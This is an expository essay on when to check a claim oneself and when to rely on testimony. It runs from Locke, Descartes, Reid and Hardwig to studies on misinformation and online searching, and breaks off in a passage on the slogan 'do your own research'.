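# When to Check a Claim Yourself and When to Trust the Group

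## What it means to check a claim or take it on trust

Most of what a person believes came from somebody else. Philosophers call this source of belief testimony, and epistemologists, who study knowledge, have long asked when it is good enough to rely on. Economists, psychologists and researchers who study cultural evolution ask when a person does better by copying what others do than by working things out alone. Both questions are about the choice between examining something oneself and accepting what other people believe or do about it.

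A parent measuring out fever syrup for a child checks a little and takes a great deal on trust. The parent can see the line on the syringe and watch whether the fever falls, but relies on other people for almost everything else, including that the bottle contains the drug named on it, that the drug lowers fevers, and that five millilitres is a safe amount for a child of this weight. Even the weight comes from a scale that someone else calibrated. People take their own date of birth even more on trust. Nobody remembers the day, so they learn it from their parents and a certificate, and the clerk who filled in the certificate was also relying on someone's word. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady gave a longer list of such examples, which Jonathan Adler quotes in an early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. Coady points out that many of us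 have never seen a baby born, and that most of us have never examined the circulation of the blood or made the observations that show the lights in the sky to be immensely distant bodies.

### Checking, deferring and copying

Checking a claim means examining the evidence for it oneself before relying on it, and checking a practice means testing it. Deference means adopting a belief or practice because others hold it, without weighing the reasons for it oneself. John Locke illustrates the difference in *Of Probability*, a chapter of his late seventeenth-century *Essay*. Two men correctly believe that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. One has checked this by following the proof, while the other has not followed it and believes the claim because he heard it from a mathematician of good reputation.

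A person who trusts a mathematician about a theorem may have thought hard about whom to believe, and may have found such people right before, but he has not looked at the reasons for the theorem. If he asks a second mathematician, he is still deferring, and how much the second opinion adds depends on where that mathematician got it.

A parent who gives a child medicine and watches the fever fall gains individual information, which is learned directly from the world. Social information is learned from other people's words, choices or behaviour. The leaflet in the medicine box is social information, and so is seeing other parents choose the same brand, even if they say nothing about it. Testimony, whether spoken or written, is therefore only one kind of social information.

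Some shared beliefs and ways of acting are also group norms, meaning that members accept them and expect one another to accept them. Adler describes truthful conversation this way. Speakers tell the truth expecting others to do the same, and a speaker caught giving a false report recognises the hearer's disapproval as fair. Departing from a norm, unlike departing from a mere habit, risks disapproval as well as being wrong. People can therefore go along with a norm while keeping their doubts private, so outward agreement can exceed real agreement.

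Following a practice differs from believing a statement. A cook may throw out the water in which kidney beans have soaked because every cook in her family did, and perhaps no relative ever offered a reason. She then has no speaker whose honesty or competence she can assess, and no argument to check. She can skip the step and see what happens, but she will learn much less if any harm is slow than if it is quick and obvious. Descartes, in *Discourse on the Method* (1637), thought that customs could be good without anyone having designed them. He compared them to mountain roads that travellers have gradually worn smooth, which are better to follow than a straighter line over the rocks. To find out what sensible people really thought, he preferred to look at what they did, because few speak exactly as they believe and many do not know what they believe. A practice can thus hold information that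 its followers could not put into words, but it can just as easily preserve an old mistake, which is harder to spot when nobody has ever stated the reasoning behind it.

### The ideal of self-reliance

Descartes respected established customs, but he is the usual starting point for the ideal of taking nothing on trust. His schooling left him full of doubts, and his travels convinced him that a man raised in France would have turned out quite differently if he had grown up in China. He concluded that our opinions rest far more on custom and example than on certain knowledge. He thought majority opinion would not help either, because one person is more likely than many to find a truth that is hard to discover. He resolved to discard all the opinions he had absorbed and take back only those that passed his own examination. His first rule was to accept nothing as true unless he clearly knew it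 to be true.

Descartes applied this programme only to his own opinions and warned most people against it. He wrote that hasty thinkers would leave the beaten road and stay lost for life, and that modest people who can recognise better judges than themselves ought to follow those judges. He added that he would have been one of the modest people if he had had only one teacher or had never learned how much learned men disagree. He still had to act while he was examining his beliefs, so he adopted a provisional code under which he obeyed the laws and customs of his country, kept his religion, and otherwise deferred to the moderate opinions of the most judicious people around him.

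Locke was harsher about belief. In the first book of *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume I*, he wrote that we may as well hope to see with other men's eyes as to know by their understandings. Other people's opinions make us "not one jot the more knowing", even when they happen to be true. He was this severe partly because he used the word "know" strictly. For Locke, knowledge required seeing for oneself how the ideas connect, so someone who takes a theorem on trust has only a probable opinion.

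Locke did allow testimony as a basis for probable opinion, and he told his readers to weigh it by the number of witnesses, their integrity and skill, the author's purpose if it comes from a book, the consistency of the account, and any contrary testimony. People also judge testimony against their own experience, which can mislead them. In Locke's story, a Dutch ambassador tells the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes gets so hard in winter that it would bear an elephant. The king, who has believed everything until then, decides that the ambassador is lying.

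Locke did not count mere opinion as a good ground for belief. If the opinions of people we respect were enough, he argued, men would have reason to be Protestants in England and Lutherans in Sweden. A witness reports something he experienced, whereas a person with an opinion may have picked it up from the neighbours. The distinction is useful, but Locke's own example of the mathematician doesn't fit it well. The mathematician offers a conclusion rather than an account of an event he witnessed, and so does a pharmacist who tells a parent that five millilitres is safe. Much of what people now take on trust consists of such conclusions.

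Immanuel Kant, in "An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?" (1784), treated thinking for oneself as a matter of character. He defined immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance, and called it self-incurred when the cause is a lack of courage rather than intellect. He thought immaturity was comfortable, and gave the examples of relying on a book for understanding, a spiritual adviser for conscience and a doctor for decisions about diet. His main target was religion, where he thought guardians deliberately kept people timid. He also thought people must sometimes act against their own judgement. An officer on duty, for example, must obey an order he thinks mistaken, but must be free to publish his criticism afterwards.

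None of the three told everybody to check everything. Present-day philosophers usually discuss a purer form of self-reliance. Matheson and Lougheed, in the *Introduction* to a volume on epistemic autonomy, quote Elizabeth Fricker's description of a person who "takes no one else's word for anything" and accepts only what she has found out with her own faculties. Fricker sees no real value in this ideal for creatures like us, and John Hardwig argued that pursuing it on every subject would leave him with irrational beliefs. Present-day defenders of epistemic autonomy mostly mean something milder, in which thinking for oneself includes knowing when to rely on someone else.

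### Reid's reply

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid questioned whether testimony needs to be justified before people rely on it. In his *Inquiry* of 1764, reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he compared testimony to the senses. In both cases the mind passes from a sign to a belief about what it signifies, from a sensation to an object or from a word to what the speaker means. People use their senses without first proving them reliable, and Reid thought that they trust speakers by nature in much the same way.

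Reid named two complementary principles. By the principle of veracity, people tend to speak the truth unless something tempts them to lie, and even great liars, he reckoned, tell the truth a hundred times for every lie. By the principle of credulity, hearers tend to believe what others tell them. Reid argued that experience could not have produced this trust from nothing. A promise of honesty could not produce it either, because a hearer must already trust the speaker to take the promise seriously, and children rely on what they hear long before they know what a promise is. If people needed reasons before believing, most could not find them for "the thousandth part" of what others tell them. And if trust grew out of reasoning and experience, it would be weakest in small children and strongest in the most experienced adults. Instead, children believe nearly everything and learn whom to suspect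 as they grow up.

This is good evidence about where trust comes from, but weaker evidence that trust is wise. A natural tendency can lead people astray, as in Reid's example of the child who runs from the surgeon who inoculated him. Reid relied on a benevolent "Author of Nature" who had fitted hearers to speakers, and a reader who does not share that premise needs some other assurance that speakers are mostly right. Veracity also connects words only to thoughts, so it protects hearers from lies but not from sincere mistakes. Reid did think that, as their reason matures, people learn to reject some testimony and to give other testimony far more weight than its natural authority would, for instance when many disinterested witnesses agree and could not have colluded.

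### Whether a hearer needs reasons to believe a speaker

David Hume had started from the same dependence on testimony but reached a different view. He thought no kind of reasoning was more necessary to human life than reasoning from testimony, but he held that we trust it only because we have observed that people usually tell the truth and that the facts usually match their reports. Philosophers are still divided between these two views. Gelfert (2018) points out in *Testimony* that most on both sides agree that we learn from what others tell us but argue about how and when we do.

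Nick Leonard opens the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* with two cases. In the first, a friend you know to be a reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won last night, and you believe her. In the second, a complete stranger tells you the same thing. Your belief is clearly justified in the first case, but it is much less clear that it would be in the second.

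Reductionists, who trace the authority of testimony back to perception, memory and inference, think a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if two conditions hold. The hearer must have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and these reasons must not rest ultimately on testimony. The hearer must also have no undefeated "defeater", meaning no standing reason to think the report false or unlikely. Non-reductionists, who follow Reid, drop the demand for positive reasons and hold that a hearer has a presumptive right to believe until a defeater turns up. Adler proposes a similar default rule, that under normal conditions it is proper to accept what a speaker asserts unless one has a special reason to object. He compares it to a computer that saves a file to the current drive unless the user names another.

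The reductionist demand is hard to meet if it means showing that people in general tell the truth. To confirm what Alice told me, I may have to ask Bill, and to confirm that Bill is reliable, I may have to ask Carly, so I either go in a circle or never stop. No one has time to verify enough history and medicine in person, either. "Testimony in general" is also an odd thing to assess, because it covers both people's reports of their own taste in music, which are nearly always right, and their claims about politics, which are less reliable.

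Local reductionists avoid these problems by requiring only that a listener have reasons to trust the particular speaker on that subject and occasion. Their critics reply that a three-year-old has no such reasons and still seems to learn from her parents, and that a traveller in a foreign city can surely believe a passer-by who tells him his hotel is three blocks away. Some critics also cite research in social psychology as showing that people are not very good at detecting false testimony, though other researchers dispute that reading.

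Non-reductionists also face awkward cases, which critics use to charge them with gullibility. A reader may have no reason either to doubt or to believe an anonymous blogger. In a stranger example from Jennifer Lackey, aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The person who finds it has no reason to doubt the report, but it would be irrational for her simply to believe it.

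Much of the conflict between these examples comes from differences in what the hearers already know. The traveller knows that local people can easily find hotels and that passers-by seldom gain anything by lying about them. Local reductionists can count this as a positive reason, and Adler remarks that it is very hard to think of a familiar setting in which a hearer has no special knowledge. The finder of the notebook has no such knowledge. Some non-reductionists require hearers to watch for defeaters, and some philosophers hold hybrid views. In one, adults need positive reasons but young children do not. In another, the hearer needs only modest reasons, provided that the speaker is in fact reliable.

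For adults in everyday settings, the camps permit much the same beliefs. The medicine label is a harder case for strict reductionists than the alien notebook, because a parent asked why she trusts the label would mention trained pharmacists and official inspections, which she also knows about from other people.

The two camps disagree about whether a hearer must first have grounds for trusting the speaker, but neither asks her to check the claim itself. Adler observes that hearers usually cannot seriously check a speaker's reliability or sincerity during a conversation, but he argues that they still have evidence. People act on what they hear, and if most of it were false, their plans would keep failing and they would grow less willing to believe. This argument is strongest where people discover mistakes quickly, as they do when they follow wrong directions. It is weaker for claims about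 things like the distance of the stars, since a false belief about that may never disrupt anyone's plans.

### One person's question and the group's

The points above concern what a single hearer should believe. How much checking a group needs from its members is a separate question and can have a different answer. Adler notes that a chain of testimony has to start with someone who knows the claim some other way, such as by perception. Everyone later in the chain depends on that person having found out for themselves.

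Suppose that a printing error doubles the dose on the label of one batch of syrup in ten thousand, and that five thousand households buy from each batch. A parent is almost certainly right to trust the label, because an evening spent comparing it with published dosing tables has one chance in ten thousand of finding an error. But if all five thousand households reason this way, and the pharmacists do too, the error goes unnoticed until a child falls ill. A single check, shared with the others, would have protected every household. If all five thousand parents checked, however, nearly all of them would be repeating work that someone else had done.

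How much one parent should trust a label depends on how likely it is to be right, but how many parents should check it also depends on who else is checking and whether anyone who finds a mistake will tell the others. Kant saw part of this difference between individuals and groups. He thought it was hard for any one person to escape immaturity alone, but almost inevitable that a whole public would do so if left free, because a few people will always think for themselves and spread the habit.

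## What doubting everything would cost

Someone who resolved to believe only what she had checked would have to give up most of her beliefs. John Hardwig began *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) by listing beliefs for which he had no evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, and that nuclear power plants were not safe enough. He could imagine what it would take to get evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not how he could get it for all of them.

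### Hardwig's argument

From there his argument goes roughly as follows.

1. A person believes many things for which evidence exists but for which she has none herself. Evidence here means anything that counts towards showing that a claim is true, such as data or a sound argument.
2. She could never gather it all. There is too much of it, and much of it makes sense only after long training, for which she may not have the talent. Hardwig had struggled with first-year calculus and suspected that he could never follow the case for relativity, however long he worked at it.
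3. She can still have good reasons to think that somebody else has done the necessary inquiry.
4. Those reasons make her belief rational, even if she could not follow the expert's evidence when she saw it.
5. Where there are experts on a question, their views are less likely to be wrong than hers, because they have studied it for longer and more systematically. If she puts her own judgement in place of theirs, she will usually end up with worse beliefs.

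Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A critic will probably deny that trusting an expert makes the resulting belief rational. Hardwig replies that if it didn't, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational. People would also become less rational as their culture learned more, because each of them could check a smaller share of what was known.

A layperson might try checking the experts instead of their claims. A patient can ask her own doctor which cardiologist is good, but then she is relying on her doctor. Hardwig thinks this kind of checking is sensible, and that even a lesser expert's opinion will be better than hers. She can also refuse to defer if she has reason to think that the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. But she cannot judge whether her own objection to the expert's view is good, because that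 takes the expert's training. If the experts disagree and she cannot rank them, she should suspend belief or admit that she is choosing on some non-rational basis. Hardwig concedes that identifying the real experts can be excruciatingly hard in practice, and his argument is weakest where she has no way to do it.

Hardwig also claimed, more strangely, that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for the expert's claim. In his view, they show only that the expert knows what he is talking about, and the case against smoking gets no stronger when one more smoker hears that researchers have made it. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, argues that a good reason to think an expert has good reasons is evidence for the claim itself. This seems right for the individual. A patient who hears from a cardiologist that her irregular heartbeat is harmless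 ought to become more confident that it is, and evidence ordinarily raises confidence in this way. Hardwig is right that the public stock of evidence doesn't grow as word of it spreads. By his own account, most of his argument needs only the weaker point that the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors, which reported on 47 sightings of short-lived "charmed" particles. William Bugg, one of the 99, told him that the team spent about 50 person-years building and improving equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. Five regional groups then analyzed millions of photographs, and one group spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the analysis. That comes to about 160 person-years, or four working lives, without counting the rest of the analysis.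 Bugg expected another team to have a considerably better technique within three years, so the result would be out of date long before a physicist working alone could verify it.

Many of the 99 physicists would not have known how their colleagues got a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the physicists know the result only as a community, not individually. Locke, who held that other people's opinions add nothing to our knowledge, would have had to say that nobody knew the result.

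### Why checking cannot go all the way down

Besides taking time, a check also relies on other things that have to be trusted. Suppose the parent with the fever syrup wants to make sure that her syringe holds five millilitres. She can fill it with water and weigh the water, which should come to about five grams, but then she has to trust her kitchen scale and whoever taught her that a millilitre of water weighs a gram. She can test the scale with a coin whose weight the mint publishes, but then she is trusting the mint. Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point about arithmetic in his *Philosophical Investigations*. Nobody could calculate with ink that kept changing on the page, but people could discover the change only by relying on memory and other means of calculation, and he asked how these are "tested in their turn".

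Otto Neurath (1932), in *Protocol Sentences*, compared people improving their knowledge to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never take it apart in dry dock. He was arguing with Rudolf Carnap, another philosopher in the Vienna Circle, who thought that bare reports of observation, such as "Otto saw a table in the room at 3:15", needed no verification. Neurath thought that scientists might have to throw out even these. He imagined a scholar who writes with both hands at once, recording with his left that he saw only a table in the room and with his right that he saw only a bird, so that at least one report has to be rejected. He also imagined a man who has gone blind and lost his memory, and who reads his own old notes with a special apparatus. To him, they are no different from notes written by someone else. Anyone who relies on last year's notebook is in a similar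 but milder position, so even a person who had checked everything herself would soon be trusting a record.

Zovko and Renić (2024), in *Neurath's Ship Metaphor*, object that shipbuilders can replace planks one by one only in dock, not at sea. This weakens the metaphor more than the argument, because a doubter who has given up instruments, records and other people's words has nothing left to rely on while rebuilding their beliefs.

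In *On Certainty* (1969), Wittgenstein argued that "the game of doubting itself presupposes certainty." The parent can wonder whether her syringe is accurate only if she is sure that it is a syringe and that she remembers what the marks mean. Crispin Wright's *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer* (2004) quotes Wittgenstein's remark that he had not got his picture of the world by satisfying himself that it was correct. It was "the inherited background against which I distinguish between true and false". Philosophers call such certainties hinge propositions, because Wittgenstein compared them to the hinges that must stay put for a door to turn.

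The American philosopher Charles S. Peirce, in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), had already made a more practical complaint against Descartes. He argued that nobody can begin with complete doubt, because it does not occur to people that many of their beliefs can be questioned. Someone who claims to doubt everything is deceiving himself, and he will not be satisfied until he has formally recovered all his old beliefs. Peirce thought this as useless as going to Constantinople by way of the North Pole. People do come to doubt things they once believed, but because they have found a positive reason to. Working scientists seem to follow much the same rule. According to Hardwig, they repeat one another's experiments only when the result is important and something about it looks suspicious.

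Peirce also wanted reasoning to be like a cable of many slender fibres rather than a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. This helps to explain why checking the syringe is useful even though the check still relies on trust. The parent hasn't proved that the scale or the coin is reliable, but if the syringe, the scale and the coin all agree, they are probably right, because otherwise their errors would have to match by coincidence.

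The regress leaves any single belief open to doubt, because we can check it while relying on others, as sailors can replace any plank of their ship while standing on the rest. A very suspicious person can also keep her basic assumptions and trust her kitchen scale while disbelieving much of what she hears. Whether her suspicion would help her depends on how often the people she listens to are right.

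### The arithmetic of blanket suspicion

Suppose that 95 of every 100 claims from a source are true, and that a reader decides to be warier of it. If she accepts one percentage point fewer of the true claims, she loses 0.95 of a true belief. To make up for that, she has to accept 19 percentage points fewer of the 5 false ones, since 19% of 5 is also 0.95. If she is equally suspicious of every claim, she does much worse. When she accepts ten percentage points fewer of all claims, she loses 9.5 true beliefs and avoids only half a false one.

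More generally, if a share *p* of the claims is true, a one-point drop in belief in the true claims cancels the benefit of a *p*/(1 − *p*)-point drop in belief in the false ones. This assumes that believing a falsehood does as much harm as believing a truth does good.

| Share of claims that are true | Points off the false claims needed to offset one point off the true ones |
|---|---|
| 99% | 99 |
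| 95% | 19 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 0.25 |

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, built a simulation based on the same idea. Its 1,000 simulated readers saw news that was 5% misinformation. They accepted 60% of the reliable news and 30% of the misinformation, in line with earlier experiments. Their score was the amount of reliable news they accepted minus the amount of misinformation they accepted. According to the paper, ending all belief in misinformation raised the score only as much as increasing acceptance of reliable news from 60% to 61%. Calculated from these figures, the equivalent increase is about 1.6 percentage points rather than 1, which is still tiny.

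The 5% figure is only a rough guide to the share of claims that are false. It comes from studies, mostly of online news in the United States and Europe, that classify whole outlets as reliable or unreliable, even though reliable outlets make mistakes and unreliable ones print plenty of true stories. The studies also leave out group chats, memes and people's own posts, and Acerbi and colleagues allow that misinformation may be more common in poorer countries. Researchers still argue about how widespread misinformation is. Undark's podcast *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024) brought together two who disagree, Hugo Mercier, who helped make the simulation, and the social psychologist Sander van der Linden.

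### How people judge true and false news

A reader can become better at telling true claims from false ones, or just less willing to believe anything. Either change will make her accept fewer falsehoods, so a study that measures only belief in false news cannot show which change occurred.

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 67 papers in which 194,438 participants in 40 countries rated the accuracy of real news items, usually about 20 each. Some items were true, and fact-checkers had found the others to be false. On average, participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large gap, and the difference was in this direction in 298 of 303 comparisons. On the whole they erred towards doubt, as their ratings of true news were further from full belief than their ratings of false news were from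 full disbelief, by 0.32 standard deviations. In the 22 papers with data on individuals, about 80% of people rated true news above false news on average.

People rated news that went against their own political side as less accurate whether it was true or not, but politics did not make them noticeably worse at telling true from false.

The finding about discernment is fairly secure, although asking people to rate accuracy may make them more careful than they are when scrolling through a feed. The finding that people lean towards doubt is less secure, because most of the studies used falsehoods that fact-checkers had already picked out, and these may be easier to spot than ordinary false stories. In three papers, all from the United States, researchers instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them and had people rate them shortly afterwards. Discernment was lower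 in those papers, and people erred towards believing too much. So how gullible people seem depends a good deal on which falsehoods researchers show them.

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested whether warnings about false information also make people doubt true information. They ran online experiments with 2,008 people in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. They randomly assigned each participant to a control group or one of six groups that saw two posts on a mock Facebook page. Two groups saw fact-checks that stressed either the false claim or the person who made it. Two saw news-reading tips on spotting either misinformation or bias. The last two saw news coverage of misinformation, with or without a note that it is less widespread than people think. Everyone then rated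 three true statements and two false ones on a four-point scale.

In the United States, five of the six versions lowered belief in the false statements, by 0.14 to 0.37 points. Four of the six also lowered belief in the true statements, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. In Poland, four versions lowered belief in the true statements, by slightly more, and only the two fact-checks clearly lowered belief in the false ones. None of the effects in Hong Kong were statistically significant. The American effects were gone when the researchers asked again a week later.

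The table gives a rough idea of when these interventions do more good than harm, if a point on the rating scale can stand in for a degree of acceptance. The American fact-check that stressed who had made the claim lowered belief in falsehoods by about 0.35 points and belief in truths by 0.11, so it does more good than harm only if fewer than about 77% of the claims a reader meets are true. The news coverage without the reassuring note lowered belief in falsehoods by 0.14 and in truths by 0.13, so it would do more good than harm only if nearly half of all claims were false. The fact-check that stressed the claim itself did best in the United States, with a drop of 0.37 for false statements and no significant drop for true ones, but in Poland it lowered belief in true statements too.

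Other kinds of training may do better. "Inoculation" uses games or short videos to prepare people for manipulative content before they meet it. Researchers who re-analysed eight studies of it had concluded that it made people more suspicious without making them better judges. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2025), which van der Linden co-wrote, covered 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that participants got better at telling reliable from unreliable news without becoming more suspicious overall. Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the smaller analysis. A few months before the larger meta-analysis appeared, Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, had still thought it unclear whether interventions of this general kind improve people's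 judgement or only make them more sceptical. The new result does not contradict Hoes and colleagues, who tested brief posts rather than games or inoculation videos, but it suggests that people can learn to reject more falsehoods without also rejecting more truths.

### Costly errors and bad sources

A sceptic can fairly object that the arithmetic treats all errors alike, when a wrong dose could kill a child and a wrong football score does little harm. Suppose a fraction *p* of a source's claims are true, and believing a falsehood does *k* times as much harm as believing a truth does good. Then a one-point drop in belief in the true claims cancels the benefit of only a *p*/(*k*(1 − *p*))-point drop in belief in the false ones. If 95% of the claims are true, blanket suspicion, which lowers belief in all claims equally, breaks even when *k* is 19 and does more good than harm when *k* is higher.

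Acerbi and colleagues reply that every dangerous falsehood could have a true counterpart, and that believing the truth would do as much good as believing the falsehood would do harm. A forager who disbelieves a true warning that a mushroom is poisonous is as badly off as one who believes a false assurance that it is safe. But they overlook what people do when they believe neither claim. Doubt is a good precaution only where doing nothing is safe. A forager who trusts nobody about mushrooms leaves them in the ground and comes to no harm, but a householder who trusts nobody about gas leaks stays in bed during a real one and may die. Acerbi and colleagues also cite evidence that most misinformation has had little effect, but this doesn't rule out a rare disaster.

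The sceptic is therefore right about some claims, but that is a poor reason to doubt everything, because people can often tell in advance which mistakes would be serious. The parent knows that the dose matters more than the football score, so she can reserve her doubt for the dose, and perhaps check it if that takes little enough effort.

Some sources are mostly false, and in the table the sceptic does better with these. If only 20% of a source's claims are true, a reader does better to believe none of them. Messages announcing lottery wins are like this, and so is anything from a group that has set out to deceive her. She has to know which sources these are, but people seem reasonably good at that, at least for news. Pfänder and Altay cite studies in the United States and Europe in which the public's trust in different outlets closely tracked fact-checkers' ratings, and they suggest that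 people may protect themselves more by avoiding bad outlets than by spotting false stories. A reader who avoids a bad outlet misses few truths, and she can go on believing the good ones.

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi applies this kind of scepticism to experts. According to *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water* (Seidel, 2014), Mizrahi argues from research on expertise that experts do only slightly better than chance, and asks who would trust a watch that was right 55% of the time. If that were true in every field, Hardwig's argument would fail, because a layperson's guess would be nearly as good as an expert's. One of Mizrahi's examples is the FBI's estimate that counterfeiting costs American businesses $200 to $250 billion a year, for which the bureau had no record of any data or method. Seidel answers that this shows only that people sometimes mistake a non-expert for an expert. He also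 points out that expertise differs between fields, so poor results in one field are weak evidence about another.

Seidel admits that nobody can defend experts by declaring that anyone who fails the test was never an expert. His distinction also gives limited help to laypeople, who often know little more than who is regarded as an expert. His argument that scepticism about all expertise undermines itself is stronger. The evidence against experts comes from researchers who study expertise, and a reader who fully accepted Mizrahi's conclusion would have little reason to believe them.

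## When a check is worth making

Doubting everything is a bad policy, but some claims are worth checking. Which ones depends on how likely the claim is to be false, how good the person is at checking, how much each kind of mistake would harm her, and how long the check takes.

### The arithmetic of a single check

Suppose a woman is thinking of buying a used car from a neighbour, who says it needs no major repairs. She can take his word for it, or spend an afternoon examining the car and buy it only if she finds nothing wrong. His claim is wrong with probability *w*. If she believes him and he is wrong, she loses *L*, the price of the repairs. If she disbelieves him and he is right, she passes up a good car and loses *M*. Her afternoon is worth *c*. Two probabilities describe her skill at examining cars. If the car has a serious fault, she finds it with probability *h*. If the car is sound,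 she wrongly decides that it is faulty with probability *f*.

Her average losses work out as follows.

1. If she takes his word, she loses *L* whenever he is wrong, which comes to *wL* on average.
2. If she checks, she still misses a share 1 − *h* of the real faults, and this costs her *w*(1 − *h*)*L*.
3. She also turns down some sound cars, at a cost of (1 − *w*)*fM*.
4. She spends *c* whatever she finds.

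Checking is the better choice when the last three costs add up to less than *wL*, which happens when

*whL* − (1 − *w*)*fM* > *c*

The first term is what she saves by catching faults, and the second is what she loses through false alarms. Suppose the neighbour has a 5% chance of being wrong, repairs would cost $1,000, and missing a good car would cost her $200. The table compares a buyer who is a trained mechanic with one who is not.

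| | Trained mechanic | Untrained buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a real fault (*h*) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of rejecting a sound car (*f*) | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Saved by catching faults | $40 | $25 |
| Lost through false alarms | $3.80 | $57 |
| Gain before counting her time | $36.20 | −$32 |

The mechanic should examine the car if her afternoon is worth less than $36.20 to her. The untrained buyer would lose $32 by examining it, even if her time were worth nothing. She would find half of all serious faults, but sound cars outnumber faulty ones 19 to 1, so most of her alarms would be false.

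The untrained buyer loses the $32 because she trusts her own check too much. When she thinks she has found a fault, there is only an 8% chance that the car has one, and at those odds she should still buy it. If she knew how poor her judgement was, she would ignore what she found and waste only an afternoon. In general, even a free check is worth acting on only if *h*/*f* is greater than (1 − *w*)*M*/(*wL*), which is 3.8 here. The mechanic's ratio is 40 and the untrained buyer's is about 1.7.

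Checks are also of little use when the answer is already fairly clear. If the neighbour's claim had more than a one in six chance of being wrong, the buyer would do better to refuse the car than to take his word, so a check would have to beat refusing. With the same losses, a free check by the mechanic beats both alternatives when *w* is between about 0.5% and 49%. For the untrained buyer, the range is only about 11% to 22%.

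The misprinted syrup label, at one batch in ten thousand, is far outside both ranges. A parent with the mechanic's skill would raise about 250 false alarms for every real error she caught. But *L* is now the harm from a wrong dose, and *M* may be only a phone call to a pharmacist, so *L* may be many thousands of times as large as *M*. A glance at a dosing table could then be worthwhile.

People seldom know any of these quantities exactly, and the calculation leaves out the benefit to everyone else who would hear about an error. It still shows what to ask before checking a claim. People probably overlook *f* most often, because they notice the errors they catch but may never find out how many true claims they have rejected.

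### What happens when people look a claim up

Almost anyone can look up a news story, and media literacy guides often tell people to. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in five US experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They picked popular articles from mainstream and low-quality outlets, usually within two or three days of publication, and asked participants whether each article's central claim was true. Several professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the right answer.

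In the first experiment, people who weren't encouraged to search rated about 30% of the false or misleading articles as true. Encouraging people to search online before rating the articles raised this by 5.7 percentage points. In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and then judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false. Searching raised belief in false articles by a similar amount when new participants judged the same articles months later, and when all the articles were about COVID-19. In the fifth experiment, which required participants to search on Google, belief rose by 10.7 points.

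The fifth experiment also used a browser plug-in to record what people typed and what Google returned. When people searched about a false article, 38% of them saw at least one unreliable news site in the results, compared with 15% when the article was true. The results depended heavily on the wording of the search. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". None of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63% of those that included "engineered" did. This is probably because reputable outlets don't use the phrase, so a search for it mostly finds sites that repeat the story. Researchers call this lack of reliable results a data void. When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches.

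Searching increased belief in false articles only among people who saw poor results. This fits the data-void explanation but does not prove it, because the researchers did not control who saw which results. People who paste headlines into their searches may be easier to persuade anyway.

Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and about 2 points in the second, though the second figure could be due to chance. So whether searching does more good than harm depends on the share of articles that are false. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, searching does net harm only when more than about 56% of the articles people look up are false, based on the first experiment, or about 23%, based on the second. If believing a false article is five times as bad as disbelieving a true one, as with the car, the thresholds fall to about 20%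 and 6%. Most news is true, but people probably look up the stories that seem doubtful. We can't tell from the experiments how often those are false, because the researchers chose the articles.

The fact-checkers agreed only moderately. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the false articles whose verdict one changed vote would not have altered, the effect was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies they re-analysed. The experiments ended in 2021, and search engines have changed since. In a smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching, with the average rating of the content falling from 2.2 to 1.9. The topic alone can't explain the difference, since Aslett and colleagues found the opposite in their own COVID-19 experiment. Searching therefore helps sometimes, but not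 reliably.

### "Do your own research"

Searching the web is also how most people would follow the popular advice to "do your own research". In *Do Your Own Research*, Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022) take the slogan to mean that laypeople should gather information and reach their own conclusions instead of accepting those of experts. The earliest use they know of comes from Milton William Cooper, an American conspiracy theorist who believed that secret societies were helping extraterrestrials enslave humanity. He told his audience to believe nothing until they could prove it with their own research.

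Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, thinks that many people with such beliefs have done research and that it led them astray, though critics often assume they have not really done any. He cites studies of online groups that opposed mask rules during the pandemic. These groups encouraged members to analyse county-level infection figures themselves and ran tutorials on how to do it.

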